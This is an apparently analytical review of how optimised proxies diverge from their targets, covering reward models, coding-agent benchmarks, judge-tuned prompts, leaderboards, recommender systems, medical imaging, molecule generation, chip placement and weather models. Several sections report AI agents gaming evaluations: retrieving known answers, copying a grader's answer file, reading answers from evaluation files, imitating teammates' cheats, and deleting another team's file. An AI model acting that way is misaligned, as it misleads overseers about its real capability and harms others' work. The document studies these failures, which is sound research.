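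Cursor, a company that sells an AI coding tool, published an audit in June 2026. According to Rogero, the audit used a model to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified. The reviewing model classified 63% of the successful solutions as known answers that Claude had retrieved instead of working out. Cursor has a commercial interest in how people rank coding models, and the reviewing model could have misclassified some attempts.

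Even if every judgement was right, the 63% figure doesn't measure how much retrieval raised the score. Suppose an agent solves 60% of tasks and retrieves the answer in 63% of those. Without retrieval, it would have solved between 22% and 60% of all tasks, depending on how many of the retrieved answers it could have worked out for itself. Only a rerun with retrieval blocked, like the Qwen Team's, could measure the difference.

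Studies also report different results on whether more capable models hack more. Cursor found that they generally do, except for OpenAI's GPT models, whereas SpecBench found smaller gaps in stronger models. These results are compatible because the studies measured different things. SpecBench's gap includes poor engineering, which declines as models improve. Cursor counted retrieval of hidden answers, which takes some skill, so a weak model may fail at it.

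### Prompts tuned against a model judge

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes the system behind the rewritten prompt in more detail. The system includes language models that review contract clauses, identify those that break a policy and explain why. A judge, also a language model, compares each explanation with a human reviewer's.

The judge gave too much weight to certain standard terms. The optimiser had no instruction to look for this weakness, but it produced a prompt that made the model begin every explanation with a stock passage full of those terms. This change raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% without improving precision. The new prompt broke no rules, so a filter for forbidden behaviour would not have caught it.

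The evidence for this case is thin. Wahi compared one prompt before and after a change, with no measurements in between, and ran each evaluation once. It is also unclear how many test cases each percentage is based on. If both came from the same number of test cases, and that number was 100 or less, it must have been 65, but none of Wahi's test suites has 65 cases. So the percentages must either combine several suites or be based on different numbers of test cases before and after the change.

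Two other failures in Wahi's systems had different causes. In one, an optimiser adjusting the prompt for a judge of code quality replaced the entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The software could no longer read the judge's output and, without raising an error, recorded a score of 3 out of 5 for everything. Since 3 was closer to the human average than the judge's earlier scores, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the broken prompt. In the other, a data error had labelled some faulty contracts as acceptable, and the optimiser deleted correct tax rules from the prompt to make the model's answers match the wrong labels. The second failure did harm the model's work, but Wahi gives no curve for either.

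The result was more encouraging in Wahi's largest suite, where the pass rate rose after optimisation by 11.1 percentage points on the 81 cases that the optimiser could learn from and by 10.5 points on the 19 it never saw. Wahi considers this good evidence that the improvement generalises, but the gain on the unseen cases was only two more passes. The same judge also scored both groups, so a prompt that exploited the judge could have raised the pass rate equally on both.

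In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) could test the cause more directly because they designed the flaws themselves. In one of their three tasks, half of the multiple-choice questions contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the proxy rewarded the model for following it. In another, the proxy rewarded agreement with a deluded user, but only if the user seemed to trust AI. The third task asked for a chain of words and a list of the chain's weaknesses, and admitting weaknesses could sway the grader. For each task, a separate true reward measured what the researchers wanted.

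Optimising the prompt for the proxy reward generally increased hacking and lowered the true reward. The researchers then had a language model delete the instructions that described the hack and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged. Hacking and the proxy reward fell, and the true reward rose. A change this targeted can identify a cause. If the extra proxy reward had come from better work, deleting those instructions would not have raised the true reward.

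The study does not show how often prompt optimisation by itself leads to hacking. The tasks contained known flaws, and in these runs the researchers told the optimiser to look for hacks, because the models that rewrote the prompts had seemed unlikely to suggest them. They also named the hack to be removed in their instructions to the model that cleaned up the prompts. Wahi's case involves an exploit that nobody asked for in a system doing real work, but it lacks the controlled comparison that Biddulph and Carroll provide.

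### Public leaderboards

A leaderboard can distort progress even if no model learns to exploit it, because developers choose which models to enter and what to train them on. On Chatbot Arena, users ask two unnamed models a question and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into ratings, which serve as a proxy for how useful each model is in general.

Singh and colleagues found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that some companies could test many private versions of a model on this system and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before releasing its Llama 4 models. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

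Selecting the best of several results inflates a rating even when the versions are equally good. If chance alone gives each version's rating a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 will on average appear 20 points better than it is. This excess would on average disappear if the chosen version were rated again, as with any noisy measure. Selection makes comparisons unfair to a developer who enters only one version, but it does not make the chosen model worse.

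A training experiment in the same paper is closer to a test of divergence. Singh and colleagues trained a model on data containing different shares of Chatbot Arena conversations and measured how often its answers beat those of a reference model on similar questions. The win rate was 23.5% with none of these conversations, 42.7% when they made up 30% of the data and 49.9% at 70%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, did not improve, so the model became much better at what the leaderboard measures without gaining general knowledge. But MMLU is a doubtful measure of the target here, because people may reasonably want a chatbot to be better at conversation, which MMLU does not measure.

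Researchers can check a benchmark with fixed questions by writing new ones of the same kind and difficulty. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang et al., 2024) did this for GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones or close copies. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Even the models with the largest drops kept most of their score, so the benchmark had overstated their ability but was still related to it.

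Wahi's work contains a small example of the same effect, with a much larger drop. A prompt for judging code quality matched the reference scores exactly for 80% of the 15 software directories used to tune it, but for only 51.9% of all 54 directories. Part of the drop may have another cause, because people scored only 15 of the 54 directories and a model scored the rest.

If Chatbot Arena's voters prefer longer or friendlier answers regardless of correctness, new questions would not help, because the same voters would judge the new answers.

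### Dose-response and single gaps

In medicine, a dose-response relation describes how an effect changes with the amount of a drug. Here the dose is optimisation pressure and the effect is the resulting change in the target.

| Case | Proxy and optimiser | Target measure | Main result | Dose-response or single gap | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward models | Reward model's score; best-of-n or reinforcement learning | Score from a larger "gold" model | Target rises, then falls as the proxy keeps rising | Dose-response | The gold model is not a person and may share the proxy's errors |
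| Tests for coding agents | Visible tests or benchmark score; reinforcement learning or repeated revision | Hidden tests, or an audit of how the agent got its answer | Up to 98 points between visible and full test results after training | Partial dose-response: exploits appear late in training and gaps often grow with revision. METR's and Cursor's findings are single gaps | Few curves show the target itself |
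| Prompts tuned against a judge | Judge's pass rate or reward; prompt rewriting | Precision at finding defects, or a separate true reward | Pass rate up from 23.1% to 80.0%, precision unchanged | Single gap, though removing the hacking instructions raised the true reward in a separate study | Few cases in production, and deliberately flawed tasks in the controlled study |
| Public leaderboards | Rating or benchmark score; choice of versions and training data | A broader exam, or freshly written questions | Win rate up from 23.5% to 49.9% with no gain on the exam; up to 8 points lost on new questions | Partial dose-response in one training experiment with three levels of data; otherwise single gaps | The exam does not measure conversation, and new questions reveal only memorisation |

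## Cases from other kinds of AI

Reward models, coding agents, tuned prompts and chatbot leaderboards all involve language models, so their proxies could fail for a reason specific to language models. Recommender systems, medical classifiers, molecule generators, chip-placement programs and weather models use different data and have different targets. Some of their failures are well known, but researchers have seldom measured both the proxy and the target as optimisation pressure increased.

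### Recommender systems

A social media feed usually ranks posts by predicted engagement. The system estimates how likely a user is to click on, reply to or share a post, multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results. Engagement is the proxy for a target that could be what users would choose on reflection, how satisfied they are or, for the company, whether they keep coming back.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) reports an audit of Twitter's ranking algorithm from February 2023. For each of 806 users, the researchers collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Overall, they rated the algorithm's tweets 0.06 standard deviations higher than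 the chronological ones, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political tweets in the chronological feed.

Users' ratings rose a little across the whole feed, which is what the algorithm ranks. The political result alone resembles a net loss, because Twitter's own tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. The audit compares only two levels of pressure at one point in time.

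Users' answers are an imperfect target measure too. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by those answers, the feed became less angry and less partisan, but the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from showing fewer tweets from the user's political opponents. Interviews can help explain such preferences. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) asked 20 young adults why they engaged with low-quality news while saying they wanted something better. The researchers excluded people who showed no such gap, so the study cannot show how common it is.

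Two experiments followed users for longer. In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 users of X (formerly Twitter) to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations but had no significant effect on wellbeing. This could be a plateau, or a question about life satisfaction may be too general to detect the effect of changing someone's feed.

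If engagement ranking had made feeds worse, replacing it might improve them. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to test five alternative rankings on the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 people over six months. Most of the alternatives aimed to reduce hostility between political parties. Together they reduced it slightly, but people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. This does not show that engagement ranking serves users well, because the alternatives were designed for other goals. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. X's default ranking therefore had not maximised time on the site, so studies of it may not show what happens when a ranking is optimised very strongly for that proxy.

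The closest evidence to a curve comes from the companies' own experiments. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, collected public evidence, including leaked documents, after a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. When Facebook gave some users a mostly chronological feed in 2020, they spent an average of 20% less time there over three months. In an earlier experiment, Facebook removed some quality terms from the ranking formula for a random group of users, which gave predicted engagement more weight. The biggest effects came from removing the terms that demoted clickbait and pages built to carry advertisements. After a month, the group was seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years it was less active than other users.

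Together, these experiments suggest that long-term activity rises when a feed moves from chronological order to engagement ranking with quality filters, and falls when the ranking gives engagement even more weight. This would meet the definition of divergence, with retention as the target. But the three points come from separate experiments with different outcome measures, and the two-year result became public through a journalist's book. Retention is also the company's target, and users may keep returning to a site that does them little good.

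The length of an experiment can change its conclusion. YouTube lost 0.5% of watch time in the three weeks after it demoted videos it classed as "trashy", but within three months watch time had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. Cunningham and colleagues also report an internal Facebook analysis of the posts that reached the most people, which users were more likely than average to call "bad for the world". This finding fits an extremal error, but the analysis compares posts at one time and does not show what happened as ranking became more aggressive.

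Recommenders also learn from attempts to change users' behaviour. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that tried to get people to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it showed a randomly chosen group of users clips of celebrities telling them to do so. The group's late-night use rose by 14.75% and stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended. Luo and colleagues argue that the clips revealed an unmet demand for celebrity videos, and that the recommender, which was still optimising for engagement, then supplied more of them. This resembles the co-adaptation that Wang and colleagues describe in language models, though here the platform had changed the feed without fixing the proxy. The experiment did not measure sleep or wellbeing, and some users may simply have received videos they liked better.

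Netflix offers a more favourable example. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) compared a frozen version of its recommender with one that kept improving, across 8.56 million subscribers over 60 days. The improving version raised viewing hours by 0.37% and the number of "thumbs up" ratings by 0.57%. The share of titles that earned a thumbs up fell slightly, perhaps because people tried titles they would otherwise have skipped. The company's researchers treat thumbs as a measure of match quality, but the recommender also trains on thumbs, so they are not an independent measure of the target.

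High agreement between short-term and long-term measures can be uninformative. *PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) simulated 80 experiments from advertising and video data and reports that the best early measures gave the right launch decision 98.4% of the time on average. All 80 changes qualified for launch on those measures, and the long-term outcomes supported launching 79 of them. Launching every change by default would have done equally well.

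### Medical AI

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined software that helped US hospitals choose patients for extra care. The software used the predicted cost of each patient's care as a proxy for need. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so the software underestimated Black patients' needs. At the score that triggered automatic referral, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients.

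Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models on the same data to predict different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. Changing the proxy greatly reduced the problem without changing how hard the software optimised, which is strong evidence of a mismatch between cost and need but not of divergence.

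A fixed mismatch can look like a dose-response relation. Suppose that need follows the same normal distribution in two equally large groups, but everyone in the second group costs 0.3 standard deviations less than their need implies. If the cut-off is the first group's average cost, the programme admits 76 people from the second group for every 100 from the first. If the cut-off is two standard deviations higher, it admits only 47. The disparity grows as selection becomes stricter, yet the average need of the people admitted keeps rising. The proxy therefore diverges from the target if the target includes equal treatment, but not if it is average need alone.

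In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues used about 158,000 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. In three of five comparisons, models did significantly worse on images from an outside hospital than on new images from the hospitals that supplied their training data.

One reason was that the models could recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. About 34% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health. Scoring X-rays by hospital alone would rank a random one with pneumonia above a random one without it about 86% of the time, counting ties as half. On the same measure, a model trained on both sources scored 93% on new images from those two hospitals but 82% on images from a third. Part of its apparent skill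 therefore probably came from recognising where an image was taken.

Zech and colleagues tested this by resampling the images to make pneumonia ten times as common at one hospital as at the other. Scores improved at those two hospitals but not at the third. This is good evidence of a shortcut, but the study compared finished models and did not track accuracy at the third hospital during training. Differences in patients, equipment or labelling could explain lower accuracy there even if further training would have improved accuracy at all three hospitals.

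Later work found similar shortcuts in other settings. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) found that models relied partly on features such as text markers on the images and did much worse at new hospitals. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that removing demographic shortcuts from imaging models made them fairer on data like those used in training, but the improvement often didn't carry over to new hospitals. Both studies strengthen the case that medical models learn shortcuts, but neither shows whether more optimisation makes the problem worse.

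### Molecule generators

Programs that search for new drugs can propose far more molecules than a laboratory could test, so a learned classifier often predicts which ones will act on a given protein. Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization*, asked whether the search finds active molecules or exploits the classifier's errors. They split known molecules into two halves and trained three classifiers: two on one half, with different random seeds, and one on the other half. The search optimised the score from one of the first two. If a molecule's high score reflects real chemistry, all three classifiers should give it a high score.

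Renz and colleagues tried a genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines molecules, and a neural network that repeatedly retrains on its own best proposals. As the search continued, the score being optimised rose more than the scores from the two other classifiers, which tended to level off. This is a dose-response experiment, and its result is a plateau if one accepts the other classifiers as the target measure.

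In *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022) disputed this interpretation. They found that even before any search began, existing molecules that the first classifier rated highly tended to get lower scores from the other classifiers. With classifiers that agreed better at the start, the same kinds of search produced molecules that scored highly on all of them.

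Their result suggests that the fault lay more in poor classifiers than in the search. The original plateau remains, since a search guided by a poor classifier can still stop making progress on the target. But the result means that the size of the gap is a poor measure of how much the search exploited the classifier. Neither study tested the new molecules in a laboratory, and classifiers trained on similar known molecules could agree with each other and still be wrong about a new one.

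### Chip placement

Chip designers have to decide where to put large blocks such as memory. They want to improve the finished chip's power use, speed and area, but *BBOPlace-Bench* (2025) explains that they can measure these only by simulating or manufacturing the chip. Placement programs therefore minimise quantities that are easier to compute, such as the estimated total wire length.

*Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2020) described a Google system that learned to place blocks on a chip. The paper reported that the system took under six hours to produce layouts that matched or beat those of human experts. The system tries to minimise a proxy cost that combines wire length, density and congestion. Now called AlphaChip, it has caused a long dispute over whether it beats other methods and, separately, whether its proxy cost predicts the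 quality of the finished chip.

*An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) found that human experts and simulated annealing did better than AlphaChip. (Simulated annealing makes random changes to a layout and sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck.) *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024), a response by Google's researchers to an early version of this work, objected that the critics had skipped pre-training, in which the system practises on other chips. It also said that they had used a twentieth as many processes to collect experience, stopped training too soon and tested on outdated chip technology.

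Cheng and colleagues have since repeated the study and reached the same conclusion, this time using Google's pre-trained model, twice the recommended number of training iterations and newer designs. They still used half as many collection processes as Google had, but cite Google's documentation to argue that this affects only speed.

Google's side also cites practical use. Three successive generations of its AI chips contain 10, 15 and 25 AlphaChip layouts. In a blind internal comparison in 2020, AlphaChip beat one commercial program 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, with a few ties. Outsiders cannot check that comparison because the commercial licences forbid publishing the details. Successful use is also weak evidence about the proxy itself, since engineers can measure a layout's final quality before they accept it.

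The second matter is more directly relevant to divergence. Among 30 placements with low proxy costs, Cheng and colleagues found that proxy cost was a poor predictor of how the finished designs ranked. Goldie and colleagues reply that the correlation was weak but positive, and that the critics had left out placements with higher costs. This objection has some force, because correlation can be low among the best-scoring outputs even when further selection still improves the target, as in the earlier example with normal distributions. But an optimiser that has already found good placements has to choose among low-cost ones like these, and a weak correlation there gives it little guidance.

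Other studies have examined simpler proxies. *Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms* (2024) reports that intermediate measures correlate weakly with final power, performance and area. *PPAPlace* (2026) measured rank correlations on ten circuits. The correlation between wire length and final timing (how late the slowest signal arrives) averaged −0.03 and was negative for five circuits. For a timing estimate made after a rough routing of the wires, the correlation averaged 0.86 and never fell below 0.78. This estimate took about 0.2 hours per layout, compared with 3.7 for full routing.

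These results suggest that wire length was a poor proxy for timing from the start, rather than a good one that failed under optimization. They do not settle the argument about AlphaChip, because its proxy cost also includes density and congestion. To show divergence, researchers would have to fully route layouts from successive stages of one search and find that the finished chips stopped improving while the proxy cost kept falling.

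### Weather forecasting

Machine-learning weather models such as GraphCast and Pangu-Weather are trained on ERA5, a public reconstruction of past weather. Developers commonly judge them by their average error against the same reconstruction. An electricity grid operator, however, needs to know how much power particular wind and solar farms will produce. ERA5 divides the world into squares about 31 kilometres across, much larger than most wind farms, and a global average weights errors over the empty Pacific as heavily as errors over an equal area of the North Sea.

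The same error in forecast wind speed can also have very different consequences. Suppose a turbine starts at 3 metres per second, its output grows with the cube of the wind speed until it reaches full power at 12, and it shuts down at 25. If the forecast is 10 and the wind turns out to be 11, the predicted output is wrong by 19% of the turbine's capacity. If the forecast is 15 and the wind is 16, the turbine produces full power, as predicted. If the forecast is 24.5 and the wind is 25.5, the operator expects full power but the turbine shuts down and produces nothing.

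Training a model to minimise squared error adds another problem, because the model learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes. If the wind is equally likely to be 6 or 10 metres per second, the best forecast by this measure is 8. Power depends on the cube of wind speed, which is 512 for the forecast but averages 608 across the two outcomes, so an operator who relied on the forecast would underestimate the expected power by 16%. In *On some limitations of current machine learning weather prediction models*, Bonavita (2024) found that Pangu-Weather's forecasts were less physically realistic than those of conventional models, and attributed part of Pangu-Weather's advantage on standard accuracy measures to this lack of realism.

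A forecast could plausibly become less useful in this way even as its score improves. Still, a model with lower global error may also be better for most wind farms, and operators can correct its output with local data or use newer models that predict a range of outcomes. The evidence establishes a mismatch between the benchmark and operators' losses, but not divergence, which would require those losses to stop falling, or to rise, as benchmark scores improved.

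### Evidence by case

The molecule experiment meets the definition of divergence if its control classifiers are an acceptable target measure, and Facebook's experiments probably meet it for retention. The other cases show mismatches, shortcuts or weak proxies.

| Case | Target measure | Optimiser | Evidence of dose-response | Best rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media feeds | Users' ratings, surveys or long-term activity | Ranking by predicted engagement | Partial: activity seems to rise and then fall across separate Facebook experiments | The experiments differed in date, design and outcome |
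| Health-care cost | Number of chronic conditions | Training to predict cost, then selecting the highest scores | None for average need | Cost was the wrong thing to predict from the start |
| Chest X-rays | Accuracy at an outside hospital | Training on labelled images | None: the study compared finished models | Different patients, equipment or labels |
| Molecule generators | Scores from separately trained classifiers | Genetic algorithm or neural network | Yes: the gap widened during the search | The classifiers disagreed before the search began |
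| Chip placement | Power, timing and area after routing | Reinforcement learning or simulated annealing | None: the studies report correlations among sets of layouts | Wire length was a weak proxy from the start, and comparing only good layouts lowers correlations |
| Weather forecasting | Grid operators' losses | Training to reduce average error against ERA5 | None | The benchmark and the operators give different weights to the same errors |

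## Cases where the proxy held, and how cases are selected

Most of the cases so far attracted attention because something had gone wrong. To judge how often proxies fail, we also need to look at proxies that kept working through years of heavy use. Some of the best evidence comes from machine learning test sets.

### Test sets that survived years of reuse

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and for almost a decade researchers competed to classify its test images. Competing on the same images can raise scores without improving image recognition, because researchers keep whatever settings happen to suit those images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked for this by building new test sets for ImageNet and for a smaller benchmark, CIFAR-10. They took new images from the original sources, repeated the original labelling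 process, and tested models from a decade of research.

All the models did worse on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. But the order of the models hardly changed. On ImageNet the two scores, in per cent, roughly followed the line

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2.

The top model led AlexNet, a pioneering early model, by 26.4 points on the old images and 28.2 points on the new ones. If the later gains had come from fitting the old images, the lead should have shrunk on the new ones.

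Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. They could almost reproduce the old scores by using only the easiest candidate images, so difficulty is enough to explain the drop, though this does not prove it was the cause. They also describe better models as more robust because these lost fewer points, but that depends on whether the drop is measured in points or as a relative increase in errors. On CIFAR-10, the best model lost 2.9 points and a simple older method lost 12.5, but the best model's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the older method's nearly doubled, from 14.4% to 26.9%. The ranking of models by score does not depend on this choice, so it is better evidence than the comparison of robustness.

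Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, provides a broader test. Contestants see a ranking based on a public test set throughout a competition, but a private test set, used only once, decides the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) compared the two rankings in over a hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. All four ImageNet authors also worked on this paper, but the competitions cover many kinds of data and model. Kaggle's rules probably help, since contestants gain nothing by fitting the public test set if the private one decides who wins. There are exceptions, and *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) plots the competitions where public and private scores were furthest apart.

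A smaller check on a search benchmark is harder to interpret. The system that led the public ranking in *MS MARCO* (2021) came third or fourth on average when the researchers used private queries. But there were only 45 private queries, compared with 5,793 public ones, so the random error in an average score was about 11 times larger, and the leader could easily have slipped a few places by chance.

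All of these studies use a narrow target, performance on new examples of the same kind. The chest X-ray models also met that target but did worse at other hospitals. The ImageNet retest shows that years of reuse did not make the benchmark unreliable, but it does not establish that classifying its photographs was the right thing to measure.

### Why rankings outlast scores

In theory, reusing a test set can go much worse. Suppose someone submits 1,000 sets of random answers to a leaderboard with 10,000 yes-or-no questions, reverses every set that scored below 50%, and then submits the majority answer to each question. By luck, each set is now right on slightly more than half of the leaderboard questions, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. The final answers score about 60% on the leaderboard but 50% on new questions. With 10,000 random sets, the leaderboard score rises to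 about 79%.

Moritz Hardt, a co-author of the Kaggle study, has studied why benchmarks rank models better than theory predicts. Part of the reason must be that people who tune a classifier, unlike this attacker, mostly try changes they expect to help on any image.

Similarity between models also helps keep their ranking steadier than their scores. Suppose two classifiers get 80% and 81% of 10,000 images right. If their errors are unrelated, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 0.56 points, so a one-point lead could be luck. If the models disagree on only 5% of the images, the standard deviation is 0.22 points and the same lead is very unlikely to be luck. Harder images also tend to lower every model's score together, which changes the ranking less than the scores.

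This may not carry over to current language models, because developers choose their own training data, which may include test questions or close copies. This inflates some models' scores more than others'. The drops of up to 8 points on new GSM8K-style problems were large enough to reorder models with similar scores, but not to put the weakest models above the strongest.

Agents can also find the answers during the test, which an image classifier cannot do. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 22 models on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the time, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating. Cheating inflated some models' scores up to fivefold, and the inflation varied so much between models that it could change their ranking. New puzzles would stop an agent from looking up published solutions, but not from reading the answer in the evaluation's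 own files.

### How widely hacking rates vary

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured cheating in 13 models released in 2024 and 2025. The agents worked without internet access on realistic tasks such as searching logs and speeding up code. In one run, o3, an OpenAI model, had to find certain entries in a large log. It came across a file of precomputed answers meant for the grader and copied them. The benchmark scores honesty separately from correctness, so this run counted as both a success and an exploit.

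| Model | Tasks completed correctly | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

Only the broad differences are reliable. Thaman reports rates as low as 0.3% for some of the four task families, but each model attempted about 60 separate steps per family, so a single exploit would give a rate of 1.7%.

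More recent models vary even more. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the safety-testing company launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 18.6% for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the highest rate as 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These estimates are rough. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, cheated in 4.1% of runs, with an uncertainty range of 1.2% to 7.8%. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, so Claude's rate could reflect frequent cheating in one scenario or occasional cheating in many.

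The two benchmarks also count different things, so their rates are not directly comparable. One of Gray Swan's examples is an agent that had to free up space in a shared store and deleted a file another team was using. Thaman's categories cover attempts to exploit the evaluation itself.

### What a low rate can mean

All the models in one benchmark face the same tasks and scoring, so a better proxy cannot explain why one cheats in 0.8% of runs and another in 62.8%. A better proxy can still lower the rate for a given set of models. When Thaman restricted file access and made the checks stricter, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks completed correctly barely changed (83.2% and 82.8%).

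Training also affects the exploit rate. DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3 started from the same base model, but developers trained R1-Zero mainly by reinforcement learning and V3 mainly on example answers. R1-Zero's exploit rate was 13.9%, and V3's was 0.6%. Because all their training after the base model differed, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, but it rules out architecture and early training data as explanations for the gap.

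A low rate can also mean that the test misses exploits. Thaman checked 50 runs that the software had passed as honest and found no exploits. But even if 6% of such runs contained exploits, a sample of 50 would include none about one time in 20. Reported rates are below 6% for eight of the 13 models, so undetected exploits could outnumber detected ones for those models.

Audits of Cybench show how much the detection method can affect the rate of cheating found. According to Kouremetis, the US standards agency NIST found cheating in 0.3% of logs, and another study found it in 3.4% of successful attempts. Kouremetis found it in 37.1% of successful attempts, or about 15% of all attempts. The audits covered different models and set-ups, so the detection method may not explain the whole difference.

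Detection can be improved, within limits. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that a language model judge was very good at spotting clear cases of hacking in programming tasks, and that hidden tests added little. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants exploits in its tasks so that software can detect their use automatically. This avoids relying on a judge, but it may miss agents that invent other exploits.

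Sometimes a model looks safe because it has misunderstood the task. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tests four language models in small grid worlds drawn with text symbols. One world tests whether an agent avoids being switched off. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got the best safety score there because it mistook the square that switches it off for an item to collect and walked onto it.

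The same model can also behave differently in a team. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied agents that could see their teammates' submissions. When there were no earlier submissions to see, 33% cheated after learning that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted. Among agents that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, although agents of this kind rarely cheated when working alone. A low cheating rate among agents working alone is therefore weak evidence that they will rarely cheat in teams.

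Hacking rates are themselves proxies for honest behaviour, and developers can optimise them. *Building strong safety evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges that calling a model "safer than its predecessor" means it scored better on a set of tests somebody built. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) adds that outsiders find it hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game such tests. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which prevents developers from training on them directly. It also sells private evaluations to developers, though Faisal reports that it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

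### Whether more capable models hack more

The evidence is mixed, as the opposite trends in Cursor's audit and SpecBench suggested. Rogero adds ImpossibleBench, whose coding tests can't be passed honestly. More capable models generally hacked these tests more, except for Claude models.

Thaman's results show how much the apparent link between capability and hacking can depend on which models a study includes. Across all 13 models, the correlation between completing tasks correctly and exploiting them is only about 0.26. Without Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, it is about 0.61, so a study that left out those two would have reported a fairly clear link. But o3 and Claude Opus 4.5 completed almost the same share of tasks, and only o3 cheated.

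Greater capability may both increase and reduce cheating, because a more capable model is better at finding exploits but can also do more of the work honestly. In Thaman's benchmark, the harder versions of the tasks offered the same exploits but took about twice as many steps to solve honestly, and all 13 models cheated more on them. If developers give stronger models harder work, those models may need exploits again.

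Training aimed at honesty could also outweigh both effects. Faisal reports that in Gray Swan's tests, Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and the newer Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. The drop could come from better training, greater ability to do the work honestly, or exploits the test does not detect.

### Failures without a denominator

Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind collected early examples of what they call specification gaming, in which a system meets its objective as written but not as intended. Rogero recounts three from their 2020 article. A boat circled to collect bonuses instead of finishing a race. A robot claw hovered in front of a ball so that the person judging it thought it had grasped the ball. A simulated body exploited a bug to slide along the ground instead of learning to walk.

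Lists like this help people who design rewards see what can go wrong. They don't show how often it goes wrong, because they leave out successes, such as a simulated body learning to walk as intended. Even if a list of 50 failures included every failure that occurred, the failure rate would depend on the number of attempts, as the table shows.

| Proxies tried | Failures | Share that failed | Failures to expect among 20 similar new proxies |
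|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 | 83% | About 17 |
| 500 | 50 | 10% | 2 |
| 5,000 | 50 | 1% | 0.2 |

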